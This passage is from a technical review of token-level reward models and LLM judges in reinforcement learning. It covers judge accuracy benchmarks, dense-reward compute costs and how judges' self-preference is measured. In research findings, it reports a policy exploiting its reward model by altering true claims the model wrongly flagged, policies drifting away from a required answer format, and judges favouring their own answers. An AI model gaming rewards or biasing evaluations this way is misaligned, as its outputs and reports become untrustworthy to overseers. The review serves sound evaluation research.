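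The probes were much better judges than Gemma itself. The original Gemma made 256 attempts to fix each claim. When the probes chose among these attempts, about 34% of the chosen ones succeeded, compared with 22% when Gemma chose by giving each attempt a written score from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the policy produce more false claims.

### Token scores without token labels

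A reward model can also learn to score tokens from pairs of whole answers, with no marks inside them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, do this with the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM). It gives each token a score Z and learns from the average score of each answer:

p(A is better than B) = σ(β × (mean Z in A − mean Z in B) − γ)

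Here β is 0.2 and γ is 2. The maths pairs required no judge. Nine models wrote a total of 108 solutions to each problem, and an answer key separated the correct solutions from the incorrect. This gave about 45,000 pairs for GSM8K and 95,000 for the harder MATH dataset.

A single pair doesn't show which tokens deserve the credit. Token scores of 3 and 1 have the same mean as scores of 1 and 3, so both fit the pair equally well. But across many pairs, a wrong intermediate result appears mostly in losing solutions, so the network can reduce its loss by giving that result a low score. GRPO relies on similar averaging during reinforcement learning, while Q-RM averages beforehand and can apply what it learned to new problems.

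Chen and colleagues derive that Z equals the Q-function, the total reward expected after choosing a given token, apart from a constant at each position. A trainer can therefore subtract a baseline from Z and use the result as the advantage, without adding up returns. The match is approximate because the derivation assumes that an ideal policy is almost certain of every token and replaces a quantity that varies between pairs with the constant γ.

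With PPO, Q-RM raised the average accuracy of a Llama 3.2 3B policy on the two maths datasets from 45.3% to 52.6%. A response-level reward model trained on the same pairs raised it to 46.7%. On GSM8K, Q-RM needed about a twelfth as many training samples to match the response-level model. But Q-RM had 70 billion parameters in these runs, over 20 times as many as the policy. It still beat the response-level model when the policy and both reward models had 8 billion. Its advantage was less consistent on general instruction-following, where an earlier token-level model did better than Q-RM with PPO.

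The response-level model ranked whole solutions more accurately than Q-RM but trained a worse policy. A developer who picks a reward model only by how accurately it ranks finished answers could therefore end up with a worse policy.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, starts from an ordinary reward model, which training adjusts only at the last token. Its outputs at earlier tokens are close to noise. Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM) adds two penalties to make them meaningful:

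lookahead penalty = (score at this token − final score)²

smoothness penalty = (score at this token − score at the next token)²

The later score in each formula is a fixed target, so training moves only the earlier score towards it. Squared error is smallest when a prediction equals the average outcome, so the score of a partial answer approaches the average final score over the ways the answer might continue. A token's contribution is the change in score when it appears. If the score is 0.8 after "The Eiffel Tower opened in" and 0.2 from "Rome" onwards, "Rome" contributes −0.6 and "in 1889" contributes 0. In Nikulkov's example, a list of Fibonacci numbers has 10 where 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the correct numbers follow.

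Nikulkov tested whether the models could pick the better of two answers, first from the full text and then from only the first half of each.

| Reward model | Full answers, ordinary | Full answers, TCRM | First halves, ordinary | First halves, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
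| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

The small models still judged partial answers poorly, which limits TCRM's use as a source of token-level rewards. Scores learned from whole answers also seem to locate errors less well than scores learned from step labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, an 8-billion-parameter TCRM had an average F1 score of 44.9, compared with 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels. The difference in size may explain some of the gap. TCRM's clearest practical benefit was in PPO, where it could also serve as the value function. This reduced peak memory use by 27% and the time per step by 19%, with no loss in the policy's quality.

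### Which of the judge's errors survive

A reward model trained with cross-entropy or squared error learns the average label for passages that it can't tell apart. Suppose a judge flags "Rome" in 90% of the answers that put the Eiffel Tower there and misses the rest at random. The reward model learns to give "Rome" an error probability of about 0.9, so the random misses only reduce its confidence a little. If the judge instead wrongly flags "Paris" 90% of the time, the reward model learns this just as well. More labels from the same judge would reinforce the mistake.

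Random errors only partly average out, because a large network can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones. Errors that look random may also follow a pattern. For example, if a judge misses more mistakes in long answers, the reward model can learn to miss them too.

Using several judges helps when their errors differ. Min and colleagues found that a detector trained on the weighted mix of four judges beat one trained on labels from o4-mini alone, although o4-mini was the best of the four. Errors that all the judges share remain in the labels. They discarded solutions with a wrong final answer in which no judge had found an error. This keeps some false labels out of the training data, but it also removes examples of the kinds of error that every judge missed. If one of the judges or a closely related model also evaluates the trained policy, it can miss the same errors. A related problem,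 preference leakage, occurs when a judge favours models trained on data from itself or a closely related model.

The policy can also learn to act on the reward model's errors. In *Features as Rewards*, the probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. Before training, Gemma kept between 29% and 44% of these claims, depending on the run. After training, it kept at most 0.12% and corrected or retracted the rest, because keeping a claim never earned a reward. Changing a flagged claim therefore always brought more reward, even if the claim was true. These changes are already counted as new errors in the 58% reduction. Prasad and colleagues could have rewarded the policy for keeping true claims, but the system would then have needed a way to tell which flags were wrong.

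### A fixed reward model and a changing policy

Like a frozen judge, a fixed reward model can't become more lenient during training. But it learned from text written by other models or an earlier version of the policy. The policy can produce text unlike anything in that data as it changes, and reinforcement learning favours text the reward model overrates.

TokenHD's detector can do much worse when a different model writes the solutions or the subject changes. The 8-billion-parameter detector learned only from GPT-4o mini's maths solutions. It worked well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but its F1 score on MATH-500 fell from 64.6 to 41.4 on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the score only to 42.5, so Gemini's errors were probably harder to find, not just unfamiliar. The evidence that a change of subject matters is clearer.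 On one set of programming problems, the detector's F1 score for GPT-4o mini's answers rose from 49.4 to 73.6 after training on a mix of maths and code.

TCRM's scores for partial answers can also go out of date because each is an average over possible continuations, and the policy determines how likely each continuation is. If the policy learns to correct itself after writing "Rome", the score should fall less at that word than before. Nikulkov nevertheless found that a frozen TCRM worked as PPO's value function, and that policy shifts affected its scores for partial answers no more than its final scores.

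Prasad and colleagues also saw no sign of serious drift. Over 360 training steps, the policy's fixes generally improved according to both Gemini's grades and the probes' scores. A longer run could give the policy more opportunity to exploit the probes' errors.

One way to limit drift is to have the judge label fresh answers from the current policy and retrain the reward model on them. This takes more compute than a single round of labelling, but far less than judging every answer. Prasad and colleagues suggest calling the judge only when a probe is uncertain. That would catch many borderline cases but miss the probe's confident errors, including those it learned from the judge.

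## How accurate token scores are and whether they improve training

Distillation passes on a judge's consistent errors, so the quality of token-level rewards depends on how often judges mark the right words. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 compare judges' marks with people's. Almost all of these tests use external judges, which did not write the text they mark.

### Scoring a mark

Suppose a person marks "Rome" as the error in "The Eiffel Tower opened in Rome in 1889", and a judge marks "in Rome". Precision is the share of the judge's marks that are right, and recall is the share of the person's marks that the judge found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The result depends on what counts as a match:

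| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical spans | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared tokens | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Shared characters | 0.57 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Any overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) use a version of the character rule in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. They calculate the fraction of each span that overlaps with the other annotator's marks, then average over spans, so long and short spans count equally.

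In training, a judge with low precision penalizes correct text, and one with low recall leaves errors unpunished. People also disagree about where errors are, which limits what these tests can measure. If two people's marks have an F1 score of 0.45 against each other, a judge that scores 0.45 against either of them is doing as well as a person.

### The first bad token

The strictest test requires a judge to identify a single token. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotation tool from the Chinese AI company StepFun. An annotator replaces the first inappropriate token in a model's response, and the model continues from there. They repeat this until the response is acceptable. The recorded annotations also serve as a benchmark of 2,126 responses, mostly in Chinese and about images. Annotators accepted 652 of them and corrected the other 1,474. A judge has to accept the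 good responses and find and replace the first bad token in the others.

OpenAI's GPT-6 chose the same token as the annotator in 24.5% of the faulty responses, the best result among nine models. In 15.8%, its replacement also matched the annotator's. These figures are low partly because the task is ambiguous. When four annotators independently corrected the same responses to 21 other prompts, two annotators chose the same token 31.0% of the time and tokens within four positions of each other 44.4% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 0.2% and 1.8% of the time. GPT-6 is not far behind people at locating errors, although the comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

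GPT-6 did much worse on the good responses, accepting only 17.4% of them. GPT-5.5 accepted 53.4% but found the right token in only 15.3% of the faulty responses. Turning GPT-6's corrections into penalties would penalize about four in five of the responses that annotators had approved. Some of those penalties may be fair, since an acceptable response can still have flaws.

### Unsupported claims and translation errors

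*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines 6,461 texts from six datasets in which people had marked false or unsupported passages. The benchmark gives the judge the relevant evidence, so the task doesn't depend on facts learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had a token-level F1 score of 0.50. A detector fine-tuned from Llama 2 scored 0.52, largely because the benchmark includes test data from the dataset used to fine-tune the detector. The detector scored 0.87 on that dataset's questions and answers but 0.32 on a set of unfamiliar summaries.

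GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 75% of the passages that people had marked, so many of its errors were about where a passage starts or ends. These errors still matter for token-level rewards, because marks that were too long included 23 extra words on average, and each of those words would share the penalty. Huang and Lane also had GPT-5.4 examine the passages that GPT-5-mini had missed completely, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. GPT-5-mini may therefore be more accurate than its score suggests, but this is one OpenAI model's assessment of another's errors.

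Reasoning before marking raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 0.43 to 0.50 and that of the small model Qwen3-4B from 0.30 to 0.44. But when Kasner and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to reason first, it marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4, and its F1 score fell from 0.20 to 0.09. The model often produced an argument for excusing a real error. Leaving out the detailed annotation guidelines lowered the score almost as much, to 0.11.

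Translation has the best data on human agreement. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with professional annotators on data from two editions of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The table gives F1 scores between pairs of people and the range of F1 scores between the four models and people.

| Measure | WMT23, people | WMT23, judges | WMT25, people | WMT25, judges |
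|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |

The WMT23 results may be too favourable, because the models could have seen that data in training. On the newer data, the judges were much further behind people when scored on shared characters than when any overlap counted, so they again had trouble marking where a span starts and ends. At least 80% of the numerical positions each model gave did not match the text it had quoted.

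Some of the errors were systematic. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators gave these zero, as instructed. The models had the same instruction but scored them highly because the translations were otherwise accurate. Training a policy on those scores would not teach it to switch to Egyptian Arabic.

Human agreement can be even lower for summaries. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of annotators had an overlap F1 score of only 0.28 to 0.34, and no model reached this level. GPT-4o had high recall because it marked too much. When prompts asked the models to be more lenient, they made more marks, not fewer.

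### The first wrong step

Mathematical steps have clearer boundaries than phrases. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over 500 hours checking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. A judge had to identify the first wrong step or say that there was none. Its score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones.

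GPT-5 scored 69.7 when it named the first wrong step directly, and 75.7 when it labelled every step and a program picked the first one labelled wrong. The 72-billion-parameter reward model scored only 37.3 on these harder problems, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. Weaker judges accepted nearly every step, the opposite of GPT-6's tendency to correct good responses. Newer models probably do better on these problems. The F1 scores of Min and colleagues' detectors are not directly comparable with these scores, because they measure agreement with other models rather than with people.

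The three models also judged their own solutions, without any training, and labelled a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a weak test, because a judge that accepts every step already matches the share written correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to find.

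A reference solution only modestly helps a model find errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested older open models on students' incorrect solutions. On one dataset, Llama 3 70B found the first wrong step 42.5% of the time without help and 49.5% with a reference solution. Its accuracy rose to 61.3% when it first wrote a corrected version of the student's solution that kept the student's approach. Random guesses were right 18.3% of the time. Kara and Ersoy's step-by-step critiques had a similar advantage over reference solutions in training.

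Log-ratio scores have no spans to get wrong, but in Nguyen and colleagues' main tests they barely separated correct from incorrect responses.

### Asking the judge twice

Few studies seem to have tested directly whether a judge marks the same words when it scores a text twice. The closest evidence concerns labels for whole texts. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice. The two rounds had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A judge could be this consistent about whole texts and still mark different words each time.

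Pandit and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a judge's errors in labelling steps mostly recur from run to run. They ran the open model gpt-oss-20b up to 16 times at its lowest reasoning setting, but taking a majority vote barely improved its labels. Voting would have cancelled many of the errors if they were random. Using the highest reasoning setting instead raised the balanced F1 score from 59.7 to 70.9. Having a judge write several critiques and vote, as in *CAPO*, may therefore remove few errors.

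How the question is worded can matter more than how many times it is asked. When models had to label every step instead of naming the first wrong one, gpt-oss-20b's score for finding the first wrong step rose by 12.5 points, while the score of Seed-OSS-36B, another open model, fell by 11.6.

A second model is not a fully independent check either. In the evaluation of *METC* (2026), a system that classifies grammatical errors, two model judges and professional annotators assessed the same English corrections. The two judges agreed with each other on 84.6% of verdicts about whether a span was right and 74.5% of those about its error label. Across the English and German data, the judges agreed with people on 62.3% to 70.9% of label verdicts, about as often as two people agreed with each other. The judges may therefore share some errors that people don't make.

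### Why one reward per answer can be enough

Even perfect token scores might add little to training. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove that a response-level reward gives the same average update as the true token rewards, even if nobody knows what those are. For any token in an answer,

response reward = rewards of earlier tokens + return from this token onwards

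In the earlier marking of the Eiffel Tower sentence, the first "in" and "Rome" each got −1 and "1889" got +1, for a total of −1. A response-level reward gives "Rome" that total of −1, although its return is 0. The difference is the penalty for "in", which the policy incurred before it chose "Rome". That penalty would have been the same whatever the next token was, so, like a baseline, it changes individual updates but not their average.

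He et al. conclude that PPO and GRPO already learn from token-level information, and that developers can concentrate on improving the response-level reward. Their proof assumes that this reward equals the sum of the token rewards, possibly discounted. A judge's overall score need not equal the sum of its token marks. If the marks contain information that the score lacks, they can improve training for that reason alone. He et al. suggest adding such marks to the response-level reward.

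The result also applies only to returns, not to methods such as P2T that use each token's own reward as its advantage. It is not exact for standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so changes how much weight each prompt gets.

The main objection is that the proof concerns averages, while training uses a limited number of samples. Suppose an answer makes 20 unrelated claims, each with an even chance of being true, and earns +1 for each true claim and −1 for each false one. Changing one claim from false to true raises the response reward by 2, but the other 19 claims give that reward a standard deviation of about 4.4. It would take about 76 answers for the claim's effect to be twice its standard error, whereas an accurate mark on the claim itself shows the effect immediately.

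He and colleagues largely accept this point. They expect PPO's updates to be less noisy than GRPO's because PPO's baseline can differ from token to token. They also propose a method that samples several continuations from different points in an answer and compares the average reward at each point. If 80% of continuations are correct after "The Eiffel Tower opened in" but only 5% are once "Rome" is added, then "Rome" gets a credit of −0.75. The method needs no judge to locate errors, but it has to generate much more text.

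### The price of finer credit

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested whether such credit is worth the computation it takes. They ran 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using maths problems with numerical answers. They call a reward dense if it varies within an answer. To compute their main dense reward, the Monte Carlo reward, they cut each solution at five fixed positions and sampled four continuations from each cut. The share of correct continuations estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment's credit is the change in this estimate over the segment. They added this credit to the usual GRPO advantage.

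The continuations made up 91% of the text generated. A budget of 12.25 million tokens for Qwen2.5-1.5B allowed 584 updates with GRPO but only 50 with the Monte Carlo reward. The Monte Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of tokens. When the comparison at equal tokens was repeated with twelve new random seeds, the deficit was 14.9 points. Three Qwen3 models showed the same pattern, with deficits of 8 to 10 points.

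Comparing the methods by token count alone is unfair to the Monte Carlo reward, because the policy never trains on the continuations, and the software can generate them quickly in large batches. With the same number of tokens, a Monte Carlo run took 0.14 hours on one GPU and a GRPO run took 0.43. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal training time, when the faster one had used up its tokens. The table shows the difference from GRPO in percentage points.

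| Dense reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic, change in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned critic, as baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

These runs limited answers to 380 tokens, which cut off 73% of the initial solutions, so the models partly learned to finish in time. Another experiment raised the limit to 768 tokens and trained models with four dense rewards, each for as long as GRPO took to use up its budget. The four-continuation reward ended 3.3 points behind GRPO, and a variant that also trained on its continuations ended 5.2 points behind. A one-continuation reward and a variant that took four optimiser steps on each batch both ended 1.1 points behind, though the one-continuation result was too uncertain to show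 a real difference.

Updates from the Monte Carlo reward aligned closely with a separate estimate of the direction that would most improve accuracy. Training with this reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token. Giving the reward too much weight harmed training, even though the updates still aligned with the estimate. At a high weight, final accuracy was 12.4 points below GRPO's after the same number of updates.

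### Would a judge's scores do better?

The four dense rewards in the 768-token experiment and the learned critic all relied on a program that checked final answers, not on a judge. The study is therefore strong evidence against generating many continuations to assign credit more finely, but only indirect evidence about judges.

A judge can use much less compute than sampling continuations. Sampling four continuations per cut generated about ten times as much text as the solutions themselves, while a judge that quotes spans may write only a few dozen tokens per answer. *Text2Grad* made training steps only slightly slower. For tasks with no automatic check, a judge has to read the answer anyway to provide the response-level reward, so asking it for marks as well may add little compute.

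The critic is the closest comparison for scores that take so little compute. It is a simple linear model that reads the policy's internal activations and predicts the chance of success from each point, much like the probes in *Features as Rewards*. It needs no continuations, but it added 23% to 24% to the training time, and once that time was counted, its small lead at equal tokens became a deficit. It was also inaccurate, with a squared error of 0.057, compared with 0.076 for always guessing the average and 0.010 for four continuations. A judge that added a similar amount of training time would have to be more accurate to do better, and the tests of marking show that such accuracy is far from guaranteed.

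The result may also not hold for answers of thousands of tokens, where finer credit could be worth more.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison of token-level and response-level rewards should count all the computation, including the judge's. Cao and colleagues did this in their Llama 2 detoxification runs, but Grad2Reward reports its saving in training steps, which leaves out the computation for its backward passes.

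Both methods should also have the same information. The simplest way to ensure this, which follows from He and colleagues' proof, is to add up the judge's marks for each answer and give the baseline the total as a single reward. If token-level rewards still train a better model, the gain comes from their placement. Hübotter and colleagues did something similar when they averaged their scores over each response. Shuffling the marks within an answer is another useful test, but Singh and colleagues note that this can also change the overall size of the update, which the researcher should check.

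The baseline also needs tuning. Singh and colleagues found that choosing problems the policy was predicted to solve about half the time raised the accuracy of two of the six models by 1.7 and 0.8 points with the same number of tokens. But plain GRPO came within half a point of these results when they doubled its initial learning rate.

Confirming a small gain also takes many runs. One improvement from choosing which problems to train on appeared with six random seeds and disappeared with eighteen new ones. Most studies of judge-based token rewards report gains of a few points, often from a single run or without reporting how much results vary between runs.

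The final evaluation should not reward the same mistakes as the training. Singh and colleagues first used a checker that accepted the last number in a solution if the model had not put its answer in the required box. Some policies gradually stopped using the box, and their measured accuracy then depended on which checker graded them. A language model judge leaves much more room for such drift, so the final evaluation should use people, an answer key or an unrelated judge.

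## Measuring how far judges favour their own text

Self-preference makes an unrelated judge the safer choice for a final evaluation. Counting how often a judge votes for itself can't measure this bias, because a model that ranks its own answers first may be biased or may have written the best answers.

Early studies mostly left open whether models favoured their own text out of bias or because it was better. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models favoured their own news summaries. Liu, Moosavi and Lin described similar behaviour the same year in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*. But a model that is far better than its opponent could pick itself every time and be right, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. Later researchers therefore tried to separate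 bias from quality.

In the studies below, the judge was the model that had written some of the answers, and none of the studies trained a model on the verdicts. The results therefore apply most directly to a live self-judge, or to a frozen one at the start of training.

### Comparing the judge with a standard of quality

One approach is to have neutral judges decide which answer is better, then see how far the model's verdicts depart from theirs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Beyond the Surface*, and call the neutral verdicts gold labels. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced it, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 voted on each pair of answers, and the majority set the label. The bias is then

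bias = how often the judge picks its own answer − how often the gold label does

If a judge picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons and the panel picks it in 55%, the bias is 15 percentage points. This total can hide errors that go in opposite directions, so Roytburg and colleagues split it up:

bias = (share of losses × rate of picking its own losing answer) − (share of wins × rate of rejecting its own winning answer)

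Suppose a judge's own answers should win half of their comparisons. If the judge picks its own answer in 30% of the comparisons it should lose and rejects it in 30% of those it should win, the bias is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0, although 30% of the verdicts are wrong. Several measures therefore use only the comparisons that the judge's own answer should lose.

Gold labels from a panel of language models can be unreliable because the models share many errors. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of twelve judges. The five best judges had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.46 with each other but only 0.28 with people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On 8.9% of verdicts, all five agreed with each other but not with the human label. A panel could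 therefore share a judge's mistaken preferences, which would make the judge's bias look smaller than it is.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the panel by using tasks with checkable answers. An answer key settled the maths problems and multiple-choice questions, and test programs settled the coding tasks. Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Chen and colleagues calculated three shares:

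overall self-preference = (own answer chosen) / (all comparisons)

legitimate self-preference = (own answer chosen and correct) / (own answer chosen)

harmful self-preference = (own answer chosen although wrong) / (own answer wrong, other answer correct)

The legitimate and harmful shares use only comparisons in which exactly one answer is correct. Suppose there are 100 of these, and the judge's own answer is correct in 90. The judge picks its own answer in 88 of those 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Its own answer is therefore correct in 88 of the 96 comparisons where it picks itself, so its legitimate self-preference is 92%. Its harmful self-preference is 80%, because it picks itself in 8 of the 10 comparisons where its own answer is wrong. Both shares can be high because a strong model is rarely wrong, so the harmful picks are a small part of all the times it picks itself.

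On MATH-500, about 97% of the times that Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest models, chose its own answer, the choice was legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still picked its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects, it did so 73% of the time. Stronger models generally had higher rates of this harmful self-preference, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

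### Taking away differences in quality

Most writing has no answer key. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore compared only answers of roughly equal quality. Two external judges, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of 20 models to 100 everyday prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, in both orders:

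bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − baseline

For the baseline, the judge compares two equal answers by other models, one of which is designated the target. The baseline is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the target in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and had a baseline of 43.4%, which gives a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative bias, −0.229, because it picked its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs and had a baseline of 42.2%.

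The scores are not precise enough for the equality threshold. The two external judges differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the threshold. On 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, human experts agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time.

The baseline mainly corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers. Yang and colleagues intend it to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but these can still affect the result. The target is chosen arbitrarily, so a judge that always prefers the longer answer will pick the target about half the time. If that judge also writes long answers, it will pick its own far more often than that, and the measure will record a bias towards itself.

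Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, held the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer,

rank bias = average rank from the outside judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. If three outside judges rank an answer 3, 2 and 3, and the model that wrote it ranks it 2, the outside average is 2.67 and the bias is 2.67 − 2 = 0.67 places.

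All eight models placed their own answers higher than the outside judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The table also shows two simpler measures. The win rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranked below its own. The score bias compares points on a 0-to-5 scale instead of ranks.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers | Win rate | Score bias | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +0.32 | +2.94 |
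| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | −0.75 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +0.67 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.02 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.64 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.55 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | −0.09 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.00 | +0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly every competitor, but the outside judges also ranked its answers highly, so its rank bias is well below that of the two GPT models. Qwen3.8-27B almost always ranked itself near the bottom, though the outside judges ranked it slightly lower still. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers fewer points than the outside judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. It probably gives every model low scores, which is why Ansari and colleagues rely on ranks.

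The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions.

The outside judges' rankings serve as a comparison but are not necessarily correct, and Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed the physicians' review. A model could also rank its own answers highly because it has unusual preferences and writes answers that fit them. The measure slightly overstates the average bias, because ranks add up to a fixed total and an outside judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. If every model moved its own answer up by the same amount, this effect would account for about an eighth of the 1.22 places.

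### Self-preference or poor judgement?

When a judge's own answer deserves to lose, the question is often one that the judge couldn't answer well. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it. Its votes for its own wrong answers would then be evidence of poor judgement, not of self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues tested this explanation with a control:

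1. They found questions on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, according to an answer key or gold labels.
2. They recorded the probability that the judge picked its own answer over the reference answer, averaged over both orders.
3. They found other models whose answers to the same question had also lost to that reference answer, and recorded the probability that the judge picked each of these stand-ins over it.
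4. They subtracted the average for the stand-ins from the probability for the judge's own answer.

excess = p(judge picks its own losing answer) − p(judge picks another model's losing answer)

Suppose the judge wrote that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, another model wrote London, and the reference model wrote Paris. If the judge picks Rome over Paris with probability 0.55 and London over Paris with probability 0.45, the excess is 0.10. Without the control, the measured self-preference would be 0.55. A judge that guessed at random would score 0.50 without the control and 0 with it.

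Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier sets of experiments, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Judge | Test | Without control | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1 | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0 | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4 | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 | 21.4 | −3.8 |
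| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5 | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

(The first value is well below the 86% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same model and benchmark. The reproduction averaged probabilities instead of counting verdicts, and it included only 20 incorrect answers from this model.)

The body of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty, with only 10.4% exceeding the control. The conference's plain-language summary also attributes the 89.6% to noise. The paper's abstract is easy to misread because it states that 51% of earlier examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if the significant half contained nearly all the self-preference.

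The 51% appears to count combinations of a judge and a dataset. The main results table has 54 of these, and in 28 the excess is positive with a p-value below 0.05. If no judge had a self-preference, about three of the 54 would pass that test by chance, so 28 is far more than chance would produce. In another 21, the excess is zero or negative.

The 89.6% matches the average percentage reduction across the table, excluding the four results for news summaries. It is not the share of votes that were random. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge picked the stand-ins more often than its own answer, and these raise the average. But the average excess across the same 50 combinations falls by a similar proportion, to about 12% of its value without the control.

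The stand-ins are the weak point of the design because they could be better or worse than the judge's own answer, even though both lost to the same reference answer. Roytburg and colleagues found similar results when they used only stand-ins with the same wrong answer as the judge, or only models of similar overall accuracy. Leaving out models from the judge's own family also changed little. The match is less secure for the news summaries because the stand-ins for GPT-4 came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

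A judge's extra leniency towards its own text is only part of the problem for training. A self-judge with poor judgement will reward many of the policy's wrong answers even if it is equally lenient towards other models. An external judge that can answer the questions itself would help in both cases.

### Whether detailed rubrics remove the bias

Choosing the better of two answers leaves a judge plenty of room for taste. A rubric with separate yes-or-no items, like those in *Grad2Reward*, leaves less. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this is enough. They took items that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed:

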